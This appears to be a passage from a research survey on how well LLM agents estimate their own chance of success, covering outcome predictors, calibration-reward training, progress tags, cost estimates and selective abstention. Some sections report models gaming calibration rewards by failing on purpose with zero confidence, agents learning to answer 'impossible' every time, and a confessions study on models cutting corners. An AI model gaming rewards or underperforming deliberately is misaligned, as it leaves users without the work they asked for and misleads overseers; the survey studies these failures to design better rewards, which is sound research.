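| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.64 |
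| GAIA (planning and tool use) | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.69 |

The new method improved calibration much more than ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, it cut calibration error from 0.66 for stated confidence to 0.03, but raised AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.64. Most runs on that exam evidently failed, which favours low estimates. Temperature scaling, the main rival, could not produce them because in its usual form it pulls high confidence towards 50% but never below. Its calibration error on the exam stayed above 0.43.

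No single feature worked best on every benchmark. On GPQA, features from the first and last steps had most of the weight, while on SimpleQA the weight was spread more evenly across changes between steps, variation within steps, and the first and last steps. Across all the benchmarks, the most important feature most often came from the first or last step.

When Zhang and colleagues trained the method on one benchmark and applied it to another, it sometimes ranked runs as well as a version trained on the second benchmark, but its calibration was much worse. The version trained on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, had the same AUROC on Humanity's Last Exam as the version trained there, about 0.64, but its calibration error was 0.50 instead of 0.03. The method transferred much better between similar tasks. The version trained on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA than the version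 trained on HotpotQA itself.

On GAIA, a general version trained on seven benchmarks had a lower calibration error than a version trained on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but a worse Brier score (0.245 against 0.233) and AUROC (0.65 against 0.69). An operator who has some labelled runs of the real task would probably do better to train on them, at least for choosing which results to trust.

### Does a predictor still work for a new agent?

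Companies change models often, so a predictor trained on one set of agents will soon be needed for another. *EarlyEval* tests how well predictors transfer to a new agent by training classifiers on all agents but one and applying them to the one left out. On SWE-bench Verified, with 16 models in the same agent software, predictions made at 95% confidence were right 95% of the time. However, the classifiers were trained on other agents' attempts at the same tasks, so this result doesn't show how well they would work on new tasks.

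The classifier worked less well on new agent software than on a new model. On TerminalBench, Shi and colleagues trained it without any runs from one model or without any runs from one agent's software, then tested it on the runs they had left out. At a threshold of 85%, its predictions of success were right 82% of the time for an unseen model and 69% for unseen software. Its predictions of failure were still 92% accurate for unseen software, but it made them for only 11% of runs, compared with 27% for an unseen model. Many of the classifier's features describe how an agent alternates between reading, editing and testing, which the software determines.

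Average accuracy can hide a bad result for one agent. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) checked the calibration of a similar predictor for each of ten models on SWE-bench Verified. The predictor predicted a run's outcome once its confidence reached 95%, which happened in 2,822 of 4,989 runs. When it predicted success, its confidence was on average only 2 percentage points too high.

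For predictions of failure, it was 11 points too high, but the gap falls to about 4 points without the 25 predictions that Gemini 3 Pro would fail. Those all counted as wrong because the model's recorded success rate was 100%, which is probably a fault in the data.

GPT-5 mini was an exception. Among its runs that were predicted to succeed, the predictor's average confidence was about 97%, but only 78% succeeded.

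One possible cause is that the new agent succeeds less often than the agents in the training data. If so, a standard correction is to multiply the predicted odds of success by the ratio of the new agent's overall odds to the old agents' overall odds. Suppose the old agents succeeded on 70% of tasks and the new one succeeds on 50%. The ratio is (0.5/0.5) / (0.7/0.3) = 3/7. A prediction of 95% has odds of 19 to 1, which become about 8 to 1, or 89%.

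This correction reduced the gap for GPT-5 mini from 19 points to 14, so a lower success rate explains only part of it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap of about 11 points for predictions of failure, and the correction barely changed it. Both gaps persisted when Cao changed the other agents in the training data, split the tasks in half and varied the threshold. The correction used each agent's true success rate, which an operator wouldn't know without checking some of its runs.

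To test whether such differences were common, Cao trained a predictor on eight agents and applied it to the other two, repeating this for all 45 possible pairs. After the correction, the typical difference in calibration between the two new agents was 2 points for predictions of success and 4 points for predictions of failure. Both were below the 5-point threshold Cao had set in advance for a widespread problem. Calibration therefore held across most changes of agent in this test, although the average did not reveal the two large errors.

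Cao then looked for the same two errors on TerminalBench. For GPT-5 mini, the predictor's confidence never got high enough to predict success, so there was nothing to measure. For Claude Opus 4.6, it predicted failure 45 times and was right about 80% of the time. The corrected gap was 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −11 to 26, which is too wide to tell whether the error also occurs on TerminalBench.

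## Can agents be trained to estimate their chances better?

Training can bring an agent's stated confidence much closer to its real success rate, but it helps less with telling successful runs from failed ones. In the most detailed experiment on whole runs, the agent mainly learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail. Nearly all the evidence comes from small models working on factual questions, mathematics and text games.

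### Rewards that favour honest probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a reward that depends only on success does not discourage overconfidence. Researchers therefore add a scoring rule, a formula that scores a stated probability against the outcome. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best score on average.

If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Brier reward is

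1 − (c − Y)²

Suppose the true chance of success is p. The agent earns 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and 1 − c² otherwise, so its average reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)(1 − c²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it subtracts nothing when c = p. An agent with a 40% chance of success earns 0.76 on average by saying 40% and 0.60 by saying 80%. A similar-looking rule, 1 − |c − Y|, isn't proper, because the same agent would earn 0.6 − 0.2c on average and so do best by saying 0%.

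A model trained on the Brier reward can earn the full reward by deliberately answering wrong with 0% confidence, just as it can by answering correctly with 100% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on this reward alone, and it ended up answering fewer than one question in a thousand correctly.

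Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by also rewarding correct answers:

Y − (c − Y)²

If the agent states its true probability p of being right, the average reward is now p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

If the Brier penalty counts double, the average reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. On questions that hard, a model does better by failing on purpose, which earns 0. When Tan and colleagues tried the doubled penalty on HotpotQA questions with some of the source articles removed, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of maths problems but hardly changed on another.

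### Results for single answers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a similar version of HotpotQA. Compared with training for correctness alone, their reward cut the expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was about the same (62% against 63%). On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21, lower than the correctness-only model's 0.46 but still large.

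Training on the new reward reduced the error much more than prompting did. When the researchers asked the model trained only on correctness to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that reasoning.

A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right, did nearly as well on HotpotQA as the model trained to state its own confidence. The classifier had a calibration error of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. But after training on HotpotQA, the model that stated its own confidence did better on unfamiliar questions, with an AUROC of 0.68 against the classifier's 0.58.

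### Search engines and code interpreters

The tools an agent uses also seem to affect its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, gave Qwen2.5-3B a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for maths problems. They compared the model without tools, with a prompt that offered the tool, and after reinforcement learning on using the tool. The table shows its average confidence in wrong answers, counting only questions that it got wrong in all three conditions:

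| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search raised the model's confidence in wrong answers, while running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, while faulty code often produces an error message. But they tested each tool on a different kind of question, so the tool may not explain the whole difference. The model that ran code was still far too confident. The good results that Li and colleagues reported for web-research agents don't conflict with these figures, because they concern ranking, not calibration.

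Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with the reward from Damani and colleagues. The 3-billion-parameter model answered only 22% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 43% after training for correctness alone. One possible reason is that the average reward, p², barely rises when the chance of success, p, is near zero. An agent with a 10% chance of success gains only 0.01 on average by making an honest attempt instead of failing on purpose.

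They therefore designed a reward with a wider gap between right and wrong answers:

- correct answer: 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − c)²]
- wrong answer: −β₂c²

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence matters. If they are equal, the agent still does best by stating the true probability. With this reward, accuracy on Natural Questions was 46%, and the calibration error was 0.30 instead of 0.53.

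The improvement carried over to new settings. On SimpleQA, which was not part of the training, the calibration error was 0.19 instead of 0.61. The agents had trained with a stored copy of Wikipedia, but they were also better calibrated with live web search, and their accuracy stayed within a point of that of agents rewarded only for correctness. Training a code-using agent with the same reward lowered the calibration error from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500, but the error remained above 0.5 on the much harder AIME problems.

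It isn't clear which reward is best. Tan and colleagues used the reward from Damani and colleagues on the same 3-billion-parameter model, without search tools, and accuracy stayed within about 2 points of correctness-only training. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, compared several rewards on search agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over eight sets of questions:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
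|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 37.0% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Correctness only, then temperature scaling | 37.0% | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Reward from Xuan and colleagues | 33.5% | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Reward from Damani and colleagues | 36.7% | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| DualStake | 37.5% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Temperature scaling, a statistical correction applied after training, gave the lowest calibration error but didn't improve the ranking. The calibration rewards improved the ranking, which is better evidence than a low calibration error that the model learned something about its own answers.

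DualStake treats confidence as a bet. The agent wins an amount proportional to its stated confidence if it is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong. The bet counts confidence below 10% as 10% and confidence above 90% as 90%. The rule isn't proper, since an agent with a 60% chance of being right does best by saying 90% or more instead of 60%. It still performed at least as well as the proper rule from Damani and colleagues, so the exact formula may matter less in practice than in theory.

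In DualStake, the agent states its confidence twice, once after its last search and again after it answers. Before calibration training, the first estimate had the lower calibration error in all four models tested.

### Scoring each step against the outcome of the run

An agent halfway through a household chore has no answer to assess, so its confidence estimates need a different training target. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to write, at every step, its next action and its estimate of the chance that the whole run would succeed. Each step was labeled Y = 1 if the run succeeded and Y = 0 if it failed. The agent received a Brier reward for its confidence at each step, so an early estimate of 80% scored badly if the run failed 20 steps later.

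In the offline version, the model learned from recorded runs without acting itself. The table gives the AUROC over all steps, along with the score of a simple baseline that sees only the step number and the length of the model's output:

| | Before training | After training | Step number and length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
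| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The baseline beat the trained agent in ALFWorld and TextWorld, but the agent's confidence still reflected information beyond step number and length. After Hathidara statistically removed the part of its confidence that those two factors could explain, the rest had an AUROC of 0.63 in ALFWorld, 0.68 in TextWorld and 0.81 in WebShop, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 before training. The WebShop figures are imprecise because the test data contained only about 20 successes.

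The choice of formula for the calibration reward again made little difference. On WebShop, training with six different formulas, including the improper 1 − |c − Y|, gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without a calibration reward.

In the online version, the agent acted in ALFWorld and learned from its own runs, with six attempts at each task. Hathidara tried four variants of the Brier reward. The calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agents still succeeded in about 20% of runs.

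Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful runs, partly because failed runs tend to last longer. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always said 5% would have had a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of about 0.05, about the same as the trained agents' scores of 0.044 to 0.054.

The ranking also improved, though by less. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. It was 0.71 for a control agent that Hathidara rewarded for completing tasks and for writing its confidence in the right format, but not for calibration.

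### Three skills in one score

An AUROC that pools steps from many runs can reflect three different skills:

- knowing which tasks are hard
- telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task
- noticing that the end of the run is near

Suppose an agent states 70% confidence at step 3 of an easy chore that it completes, and 20% at step 28 of a hard chore that it fails. It has ranked the two steps correctly, but any of the three skills could explain the ranking.

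Hathidara separates the effects of task difficulty and position in the run by restricting which steps are compared. Replacing each step's confidence with the average for its task isolates knowledge of difficulty. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, and comparing them at the same step number also removes the effect of position.

Over whole online ALFWorld runs, ranking steps only by how early they came gave an AUROC of about 0.84, higher than the 0.74 to 0.80 reached by the trained agents' confidence. Within the first three steps, this ranking was no better than chance, so the agents' gains there must have come from something other than a step's position.

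The improvements came mainly from the agents recognizing which tasks were hard, and doing so sooner. At the first step, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In one test, where the untrained agent always chose its most likely output, its first-step estimate of success was exactly 50% for all 64 tasks. It began to distinguish between tasks only after receiving feedback from the environment.

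By the third step, however, the untrained agent could already sort tasks fairly well by their chance of success. It succeeded on 36% of the tasks in the half where its early confidence was highest, compared with 20% of all tasks. Training did not improve the 36% figure, so its main benefit was providing the information a step or two earlier. Training also made very high confidence more informative. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

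After training, the agents were not clearly better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same ALFWorld task. The AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterwards. Only 7 to 13 tasks had mixed results both before and after training, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

In TextWorld, this AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, where it was still close to 0.5 after training. Hathidara also couldn't determine whether the gain came from the calibration reward or from the agent writing its confidence in the required format more consistently.

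### Larger models and real software

Hathidara also trained a model with 14 billion parameters in ALFWorld. Its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. In online WebShop runs, fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded, which was too few to assess the method. Each online result comes from a single training run, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

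*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* comes closer to real work, with models of 7 to 30 billion parameters fixing real software. It trains the agent to write better tests of its own patches. These tests return pass or fail instead of a probability. During training, the system creates faulty versions of each patch and rewards the agent for the share its test catches. The agent loses 0.5 points if its test accepts a patch that the official tests reject, and 0.25 if its test rejects a good one.

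The trained agent's tests rejected 87% of the incorrect patches in a fixed collection, up from 73% before this stage of training, and accepted more of the correct ones. Of the patches that passed, 42% were correct, compared with 27% for the original model, so most passing patches were still wrong.

No one appears to have published a test of training a current frontier agent to predict its own success. The closest work on a large commercial model, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, concerns a different kind of self-report. It describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to add a "confession" about whether it followed its instructions and whether it cut corners.

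The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. Willison (2026) quotes the researchers comparing this to an anonymous tip line, because a model that cheated can keep its reward for the task and earn another by admitting what it did. OpenAI reports that the confessions are usually accurate and that most errors come from honest confusion.

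## Can agents tell how much of a task is done and how much is left?

Agents often misjudge their progress and tend to underestimate the resources they still need to finish a task. In tests published in 2026, some models lost track of their progress partway through a task, and others often failed to recognise that they had finished. Models did not often warn that they would fail until they were near the end of their budget, but stopping at the first warning still saved a lot of computation.

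### Three meanings of progress

"Progress" can refer to three different quantities:

- the share of subgoals completed
- the probability that the run will eventually succeed
- the cost still to be paid, in tokens, time or money

Suppose an agent has to copy ten years of sales records into a new database, but the file for the last year is damaged beyond repair. Once it has copied the first nine years of records, it has completed 90% of its subgoals but has no chance of finishing the task. How much more time and compute it uses depends on when it gives up. Conversely, an agent that has spent an hour looking for a bug may have completed no subgoals, yet need only a one-line change to finish.

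*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) uses the first meaning. An LLM judge checks each subgoal, and progress is the proportion achieved. This measure gives every subgoal equal weight, so a score of nine out of ten is a poor guide to the remaining work if the tenth subgoal is the hardest. The judge in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, can also check whether each subgoal is feasible, which would reveal the damaged file.

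### Reporting the current stage

Much agent software relies on the model to signal when a task is finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined 17 widely used frameworks for building agents. In 13 of them, the model's output normally determines whether the agent keeps running. For example, the agent may stop when the model generates a certain phrase, calls a "finish" tool or replies without calling any tools.

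To test whether models can report their progress, the researchers added one instruction to tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Advani used. Every message to the customer had to end with one of four tags:

- needs information: the agent is still gathering information
- ready: it is about to act but has changed nothing yet
- partway: something has changed, but the task is not done
- completed: nothing remains to be done

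To find the correct tag, Wang and colleagues replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and inspected its state. For example, if the agent had changed a phone's settings but the connection was still too slow, the correct tag was "partway". The state can't show whether an agent is still gathering information, so before anything had changed, either of the first two tags counted as correct. The test has an objective answer, but it measures the stage of the task rather than the percentage completed.

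Eleven models attempted all the telecom tasks in September 2026. Four of them left out the tag at least 90% of the time. The table shows how often the other seven gave the correct tag:

| Model | Before any change | Partway | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 16% | 84% |
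| Grok 4.6 | 96% | 54% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 74% | 64% |

Newer GPT models were much better than older ones at recognising that a task was under way, but worse at recognising that it was finished. Claude Opus 5, which ran on 106 of the 114 tasks, was also more accurate partway through a task (95%) than at completion (64%).

When models were wrong partway through, they usually gave a tag for a stage they had already left. For the five models that did worst at this stage, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags meant that nothing had changed yet, and the rest meant that the task was complete. Accuracy also fell as the work went on. For Claude Sonnet 5, it dropped from 31% in the first fifth of the partway stage to 5% in the last fifth.

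Some of these errors may be disagreements about what the tags mean. For example, an agent that has fixed one of three faults and is asking the customer about the next is both partway through the task and gathering information. The three models whose tags were most consistently wrong did worst on tasks with several faults, where this situation is common. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra never used "completed" after correctly transferring a customer to a human, perhaps because the customer's problem was still unsolved.

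GPT-6 Astra's results also depend on how the software reads its replies. The model wrapped every message in a data format called JSON, and the researchers' strict parser rejected all of its tags. The table counts the tags inside the JSON for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A real system that relied on the strict parser would have received no progress reports from GPT-6 Astra.

A second test distinguished between knowing a task's stage and reporting it. Wang and colleagues wrote 12 scheduling and customer-support scenarios and fixed the conversation up to each point where a report was due. Six of the seven models reported significantly better once the task was finished than they did earlier. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gave a correct report 98% of the time at the end but only 1% of the time when it was ready to act. In most failures, the model gave no report or made a tool call instead. Stating the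 true stage in the prompt did not generally close the gap, so the models' main difficulty in this test was giving a report when one was due.

Missing reports can still cause tasks to fail if the software depends on them. The researchers compared two configurations on the same scenarios, one that stopped according to the model's progress tags and one that stopped when a reply contained no tool call. The completion rate was 13 percentage points lower with tags. In that version, 22.7% of runs stopped because a tag was missing and only 1.6% because the model claimed completion too early. The two versions also had different instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference. There is little reason to rely on the model's tag when software can check the state of the task directly.

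### Estimating the remaining cost

An agent with a limited budget needs to know whether it has enough left to finish. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) used recorded runs to test whether models can judge this. The agent first worked through the task without a budget limit. The researchers then showed the same model the run up to a given turn and told it the budget and how much the run had used so far. The model had to give a range for how much more of the budget the run would use, or declare the task impossible. They repeated this for every turn except the last, but only for a sample of turns in the long coding runs. Asking during the original run would have used extra tokens and changed the usage they were trying to measure.

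If C_k is the cost up to turn k and C_T is the cost of the whole run, the quantity to predict is

R_k = C_T − C_k

For runs that succeeded within the budget, a range from L to H scores zero if it misses R_k. Otherwise its score is

max(0, 1 − (H − L) / R_k)

If the run will use another 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6 and a range of 950 to 1,050 scores 0.9. A range of 500 to 900 scores 0 because it doesn't include 1,000. The formula rewards narrow ranges because a model could otherwise be right every time by giving a range of zero to a million.

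The study used four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with a limit of 2,500 tokens
- Search-R1, questions that need several searches, with a limit of 3,500 tokens
- SWE-bench, the coding benchmark
- Warehouse, a simulated electronics business with limits on spending, time and storage space

The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, more estimates were too low than too high. The best result was Gemini's on Warehouse, where its ranges contained the true cost 50% of the time. On SWE-bench, the figure varied from 7% for Qwen to 44% for GPT-5.2 Instant.

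How often a model succeeded at a task was only weakly related to how well it estimated the task's cost. On Search-R1, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76% against 71%), but its estimated ranges contained the true cost less often (23% against 37%).

The models did more than extrapolate from past use. On Warehouse, Lin, Wang and colleagues compared the models' estimates with a simple rule that assumes every future turn will use as much of a resource as the average turn so far. The models usually beat this rule for storage space, especially early in the run, but the rule was often just as good for spending.

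Recognising failure was even harder. When failing runs had used 60% of their budget, the models still judged more than 70% of them feasible. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. On Search-R1, three of the five models never correctly identified a failing run, partly because most runs there lasted only a few turns.

In this study, "impossible" means that the recorded run failed or went over its budget. In Warehouse, the researchers deliberately set half of the targets out of reach. These labels are useful for deciding whether to stop a particular run, but they don't show that the task can't be done, because another attempt or a larger budget might have succeeded.

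### Stopping at the first "impossible"

Lin, Wang and colleagues then worked out what would have happened if each run had stopped the first time the model said "impossible". The table combines all four environments. A false abort here is an "impossible" at any turn of a run that went on to succeed:

| Model | False aborts (share of estimates) | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
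| GPT-5.2 Instant | 6.6% | 124 of 215 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8% | 123 of 221 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 101 of 183 | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.9% | 140 of 306 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.2% | 62 of 169 | 28% |

The policy lowered overall success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Gemini's results look better than GPT-5.2 Instant's for most purposes, because Gemini saved nearly as much with less than half the rate of false aborts.

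The savings are surprisingly large given how late most warnings came. One likely reason is that a single early warning stops a run, even if the model would have reversed it one turn later. Long runs also use a large share of the tokens and give the model more chances to issue a warning. The savings were largest on Warehouse and SWE-bench and close to zero on Search-R1.

The more often a model estimates whether it can succeed, the more likely it is to abort a run wrongly. If it has a 3% chance of wrongly answering "impossible" at each turn, and these errors are independent, it will stop 26% of ten-turn runs that would have succeeded. The errors probably cluster in a few runs, which would help explain why the actual loss of successes was much smaller. An operator with longer runs should still measure the share of runs wrongly stopped instead of relying on the error rate per estimate.

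### Training an agent to estimate cost

Training helped much more with recognising failure than with estimating cost. Lin, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a simpler version of Sokoban, first by showing it correct answers and then with reinforcement learning. The first step alone raised its accuracy at judging whether a run would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were feasible, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. The untrained model scored far below that, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required format.

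The share of ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47% after both stages of training. The midpoint of the range was typically off by 28%. The 47% figure, which the study describes as a ceiling, applies to one model on one puzzle and to fairly narrow ranges. Training on much wider ranges raised the share containing the true cost above 90%, but their midpoints were typically off by 170%, which made them useless for planning.

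With the same method, coverage reached 57% on Search-R1 and 78.5% for spending in Warehouse, but the trained model produced no usable ranges on SWE-bench. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their score. Reinforcement learning alone failed completely because the model learned to answer "impossible" every time or to give answers in an invalid format.

### Learning the value of each step

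Developers also train separate models, called process reward models, to score an agent's individual steps. These models originally judged whether each line of a mathematical solution was correct. An agent's actions are harder to label as correct or incorrect, because clicking the wrong link may do no harm if the agent can go back, and an agent trying to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in.

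Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, therefore score a step by its effect on the final outcome. They define two quantities. The "promise" of action a in situation s, written Q(s, a), is the expected final reward after taking it, which is the probability of success if a success earns 1 and a failure 0. "Progress" is the change in promise from one step to the next:

progress at step t = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

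If logging in raises the agent's chance of posting the comment from 40% to 55%, logging in counts as 15 percentage points of progress, even though the agent has left the page. Copying nine years of records counts as no progress if the goal is impossible, because the chance of success stays at zero.

The final reward is the only external measure of success in this method. One way to label earlier steps is to restart the agent from each step many times and see whether it ever succeeds, but this takes a lot of compute. Xi and colleagues instead train the model to match the final reward at the last step. At earlier steps, they train it to match a blend of the final reward and its own estimates from later steps, so information about the outcome gradually spreads back to the start of the run. The labels depend on the agent that produced the runs, because a step that is promising for a strong agent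 may be hopeless for a weak one.

The scores helped agents choose between actions. On WebShop, a set of shopping tasks, a 3-billion-parameter agent that used AgentPRM to search through alternatives succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 54.5% when the scoring model had learned only promise. On BabyAI's grid-world tasks, the difference was less than one percentage point. These tests show that the model ranks actions usefully, but they don't show that a promise score of 60% means a 60% chance of success.

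Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, obtain step scores without training a new model. They compare a model that has been through reinforcement learning with a reference model, ideally the version from just before that training. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, while a penalty or limit keeps the model close to the reference. In theory, the best possible model under such a penalty satisfies

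π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp(A(s, a) / β)

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to action a, β is the strength of the penalty, and A is the advantage of the action over the model's average behaviour. Taking logarithms gives the score, which the researchers call the progress advantage:

A(s, a) = β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

If training raised the probability of an action from 30% to 60%, the score is β log 2, or about 0.69β. Comparing two models also cancels much of the effect of unusual wording, which can lower ordinary token probabilities even for correct tool calls.

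This method treats the reward from the model's original training as the ground truth and assumes that the model learned to maximise it. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly test this assumption, because companies rarely publish training details. Companies also rarely release the exact reference model. In a Sokoban test with the exact reference model, choosing attempts by their score gave a successful one for every puzzle. With an earlier base model as a substitute, choosing by score was only 4.1 points better than choosing at random.

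The researchers also used the score to predict whether finished tau2-bench runs by four small models had succeeded. On airline tasks, its average AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. On retail tasks, the judge did better, at 0.82 against 0.69. The airline set has only 50 tasks. The researchers also chose the best way of combining token scores for each application, which probably inflated their method's results.

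Other methods use a language model to supply the missing progress labels. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes progress in words, such as "found the milk", instead of numbers. A language model reviews successful runs, picks out the essential actions and describes the stage each one belongs to. An agent trained on these descriptions needs to remember only its current stage and a few useful observations. Across eight environments, it completed 81% of tasks and took an average of 9.5 steps, compared with 13 for the previous best system. Because the labels come only from successful runs, they give the agent no examples of work that isn't making progress.

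In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have the agent give a live estimate of its progress, as a percentage, at every step. After the run, the agent learns the outcome and revises all its estimates. Training rewards it for steps that raised the revised estimate and for live estimates that agree with the revised ones. On WebShop, this improved average success rates by 6 to 12 points over training that only asked for live estimates.

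The researchers say they can't measure the accuracy of these percentages, because these tasks have no objective measure of progress. They instead report how much higher the estimates are in successful runs than in failed ones, averaged over the steps:

| Model | Baseline | After training with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1 points | 31.6 points |
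| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 points | 19.3 points |

The comparison is uneven because the baseline agents gave their estimates while still working, whereas the trained agents gave theirs after learning whether they had succeeded. Knowing the result should widen the gap, so the table doesn't show that the trained agents can foresee failure.

Asking an agent to estimate its progress can make it perform worse. In a pilot test by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.1 succeeded on 42.8% of WebShop tasks normally and on 36.3% when it had to estimate its progress before each action. A DeepSeek model fell from 57.4% to 53.5%. In one run, the agent put its progress at 80% because it believed it had selected a colour that was only listed as an option. Showing the models example runs with progress annotated in hindsight raised success to 47.3% for GPT-5.1 and 59.6% for the DeepSeek model. Examples with random percentages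 and made-up explanations gave 45.3% and 57.8%, so part of the benefit came simply from seeing example runs.

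## How reliable can an agent become by declining tasks?

An agent can become much more reliable by declining the tasks it seems least likely to complete, but only if it ranks tasks well by its chance of success. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks and ranks them as poorly as the agents in most coding studies would have to decline nearly all of them to reach a 95% success rate on the rest.

### The risk-coverage curve

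*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studied this trade-off between coverage and accuracy in classifiers that may refuse to answer, and called it the risk-coverage trade-off. For an agent, coverage is the share of tasks it accepts, and selective risk is the failure rate among those tasks.

Suppose an agent ranks ten tasks from most to least confident, and the outcomes in that order are three successes, a failure, two successes, a failure, a success and two failures. If it accepts only the top three, its coverage is 30% and its selective risk is zero. If it accepts six, one of them fails, so the risk is 17%. If it accepts all ten, the risk is 40%. Plotting the risk at every level of coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

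A perfect ranking would put all six successes first and keep the risk at zero up to 60% coverage. No ranking can do better, because declining a task can't turn a failure into a success.

Two systems should be compared at the same coverage. In their question-answering study, *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first looks more reliable, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was surest of.

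### Chow's rule

The best point on the curve depends on the penalties for failing and declining. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the optimal rule for pattern recognition systems, and it applies equally to agents. Suppose the penalty is 10 for failing, 1 for declining and 0 for succeeding. If the chance of success is p, the average penalty for an attempt is 10(1 − p). This is less than 1 when p is above 90%, so the agent should accept only tasks it has more than a 90% chance of completing.

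In general, if a failure costs F and declining costs D, the agent should accept when

p > 1 − D/F

If declining costs 5 instead of 1, the threshold falls to 50%. If it costs as much as failing, the agent should attempt everything.

The rule works only if the probabilities are right, since an overconfident agent will accept tasks it should decline.

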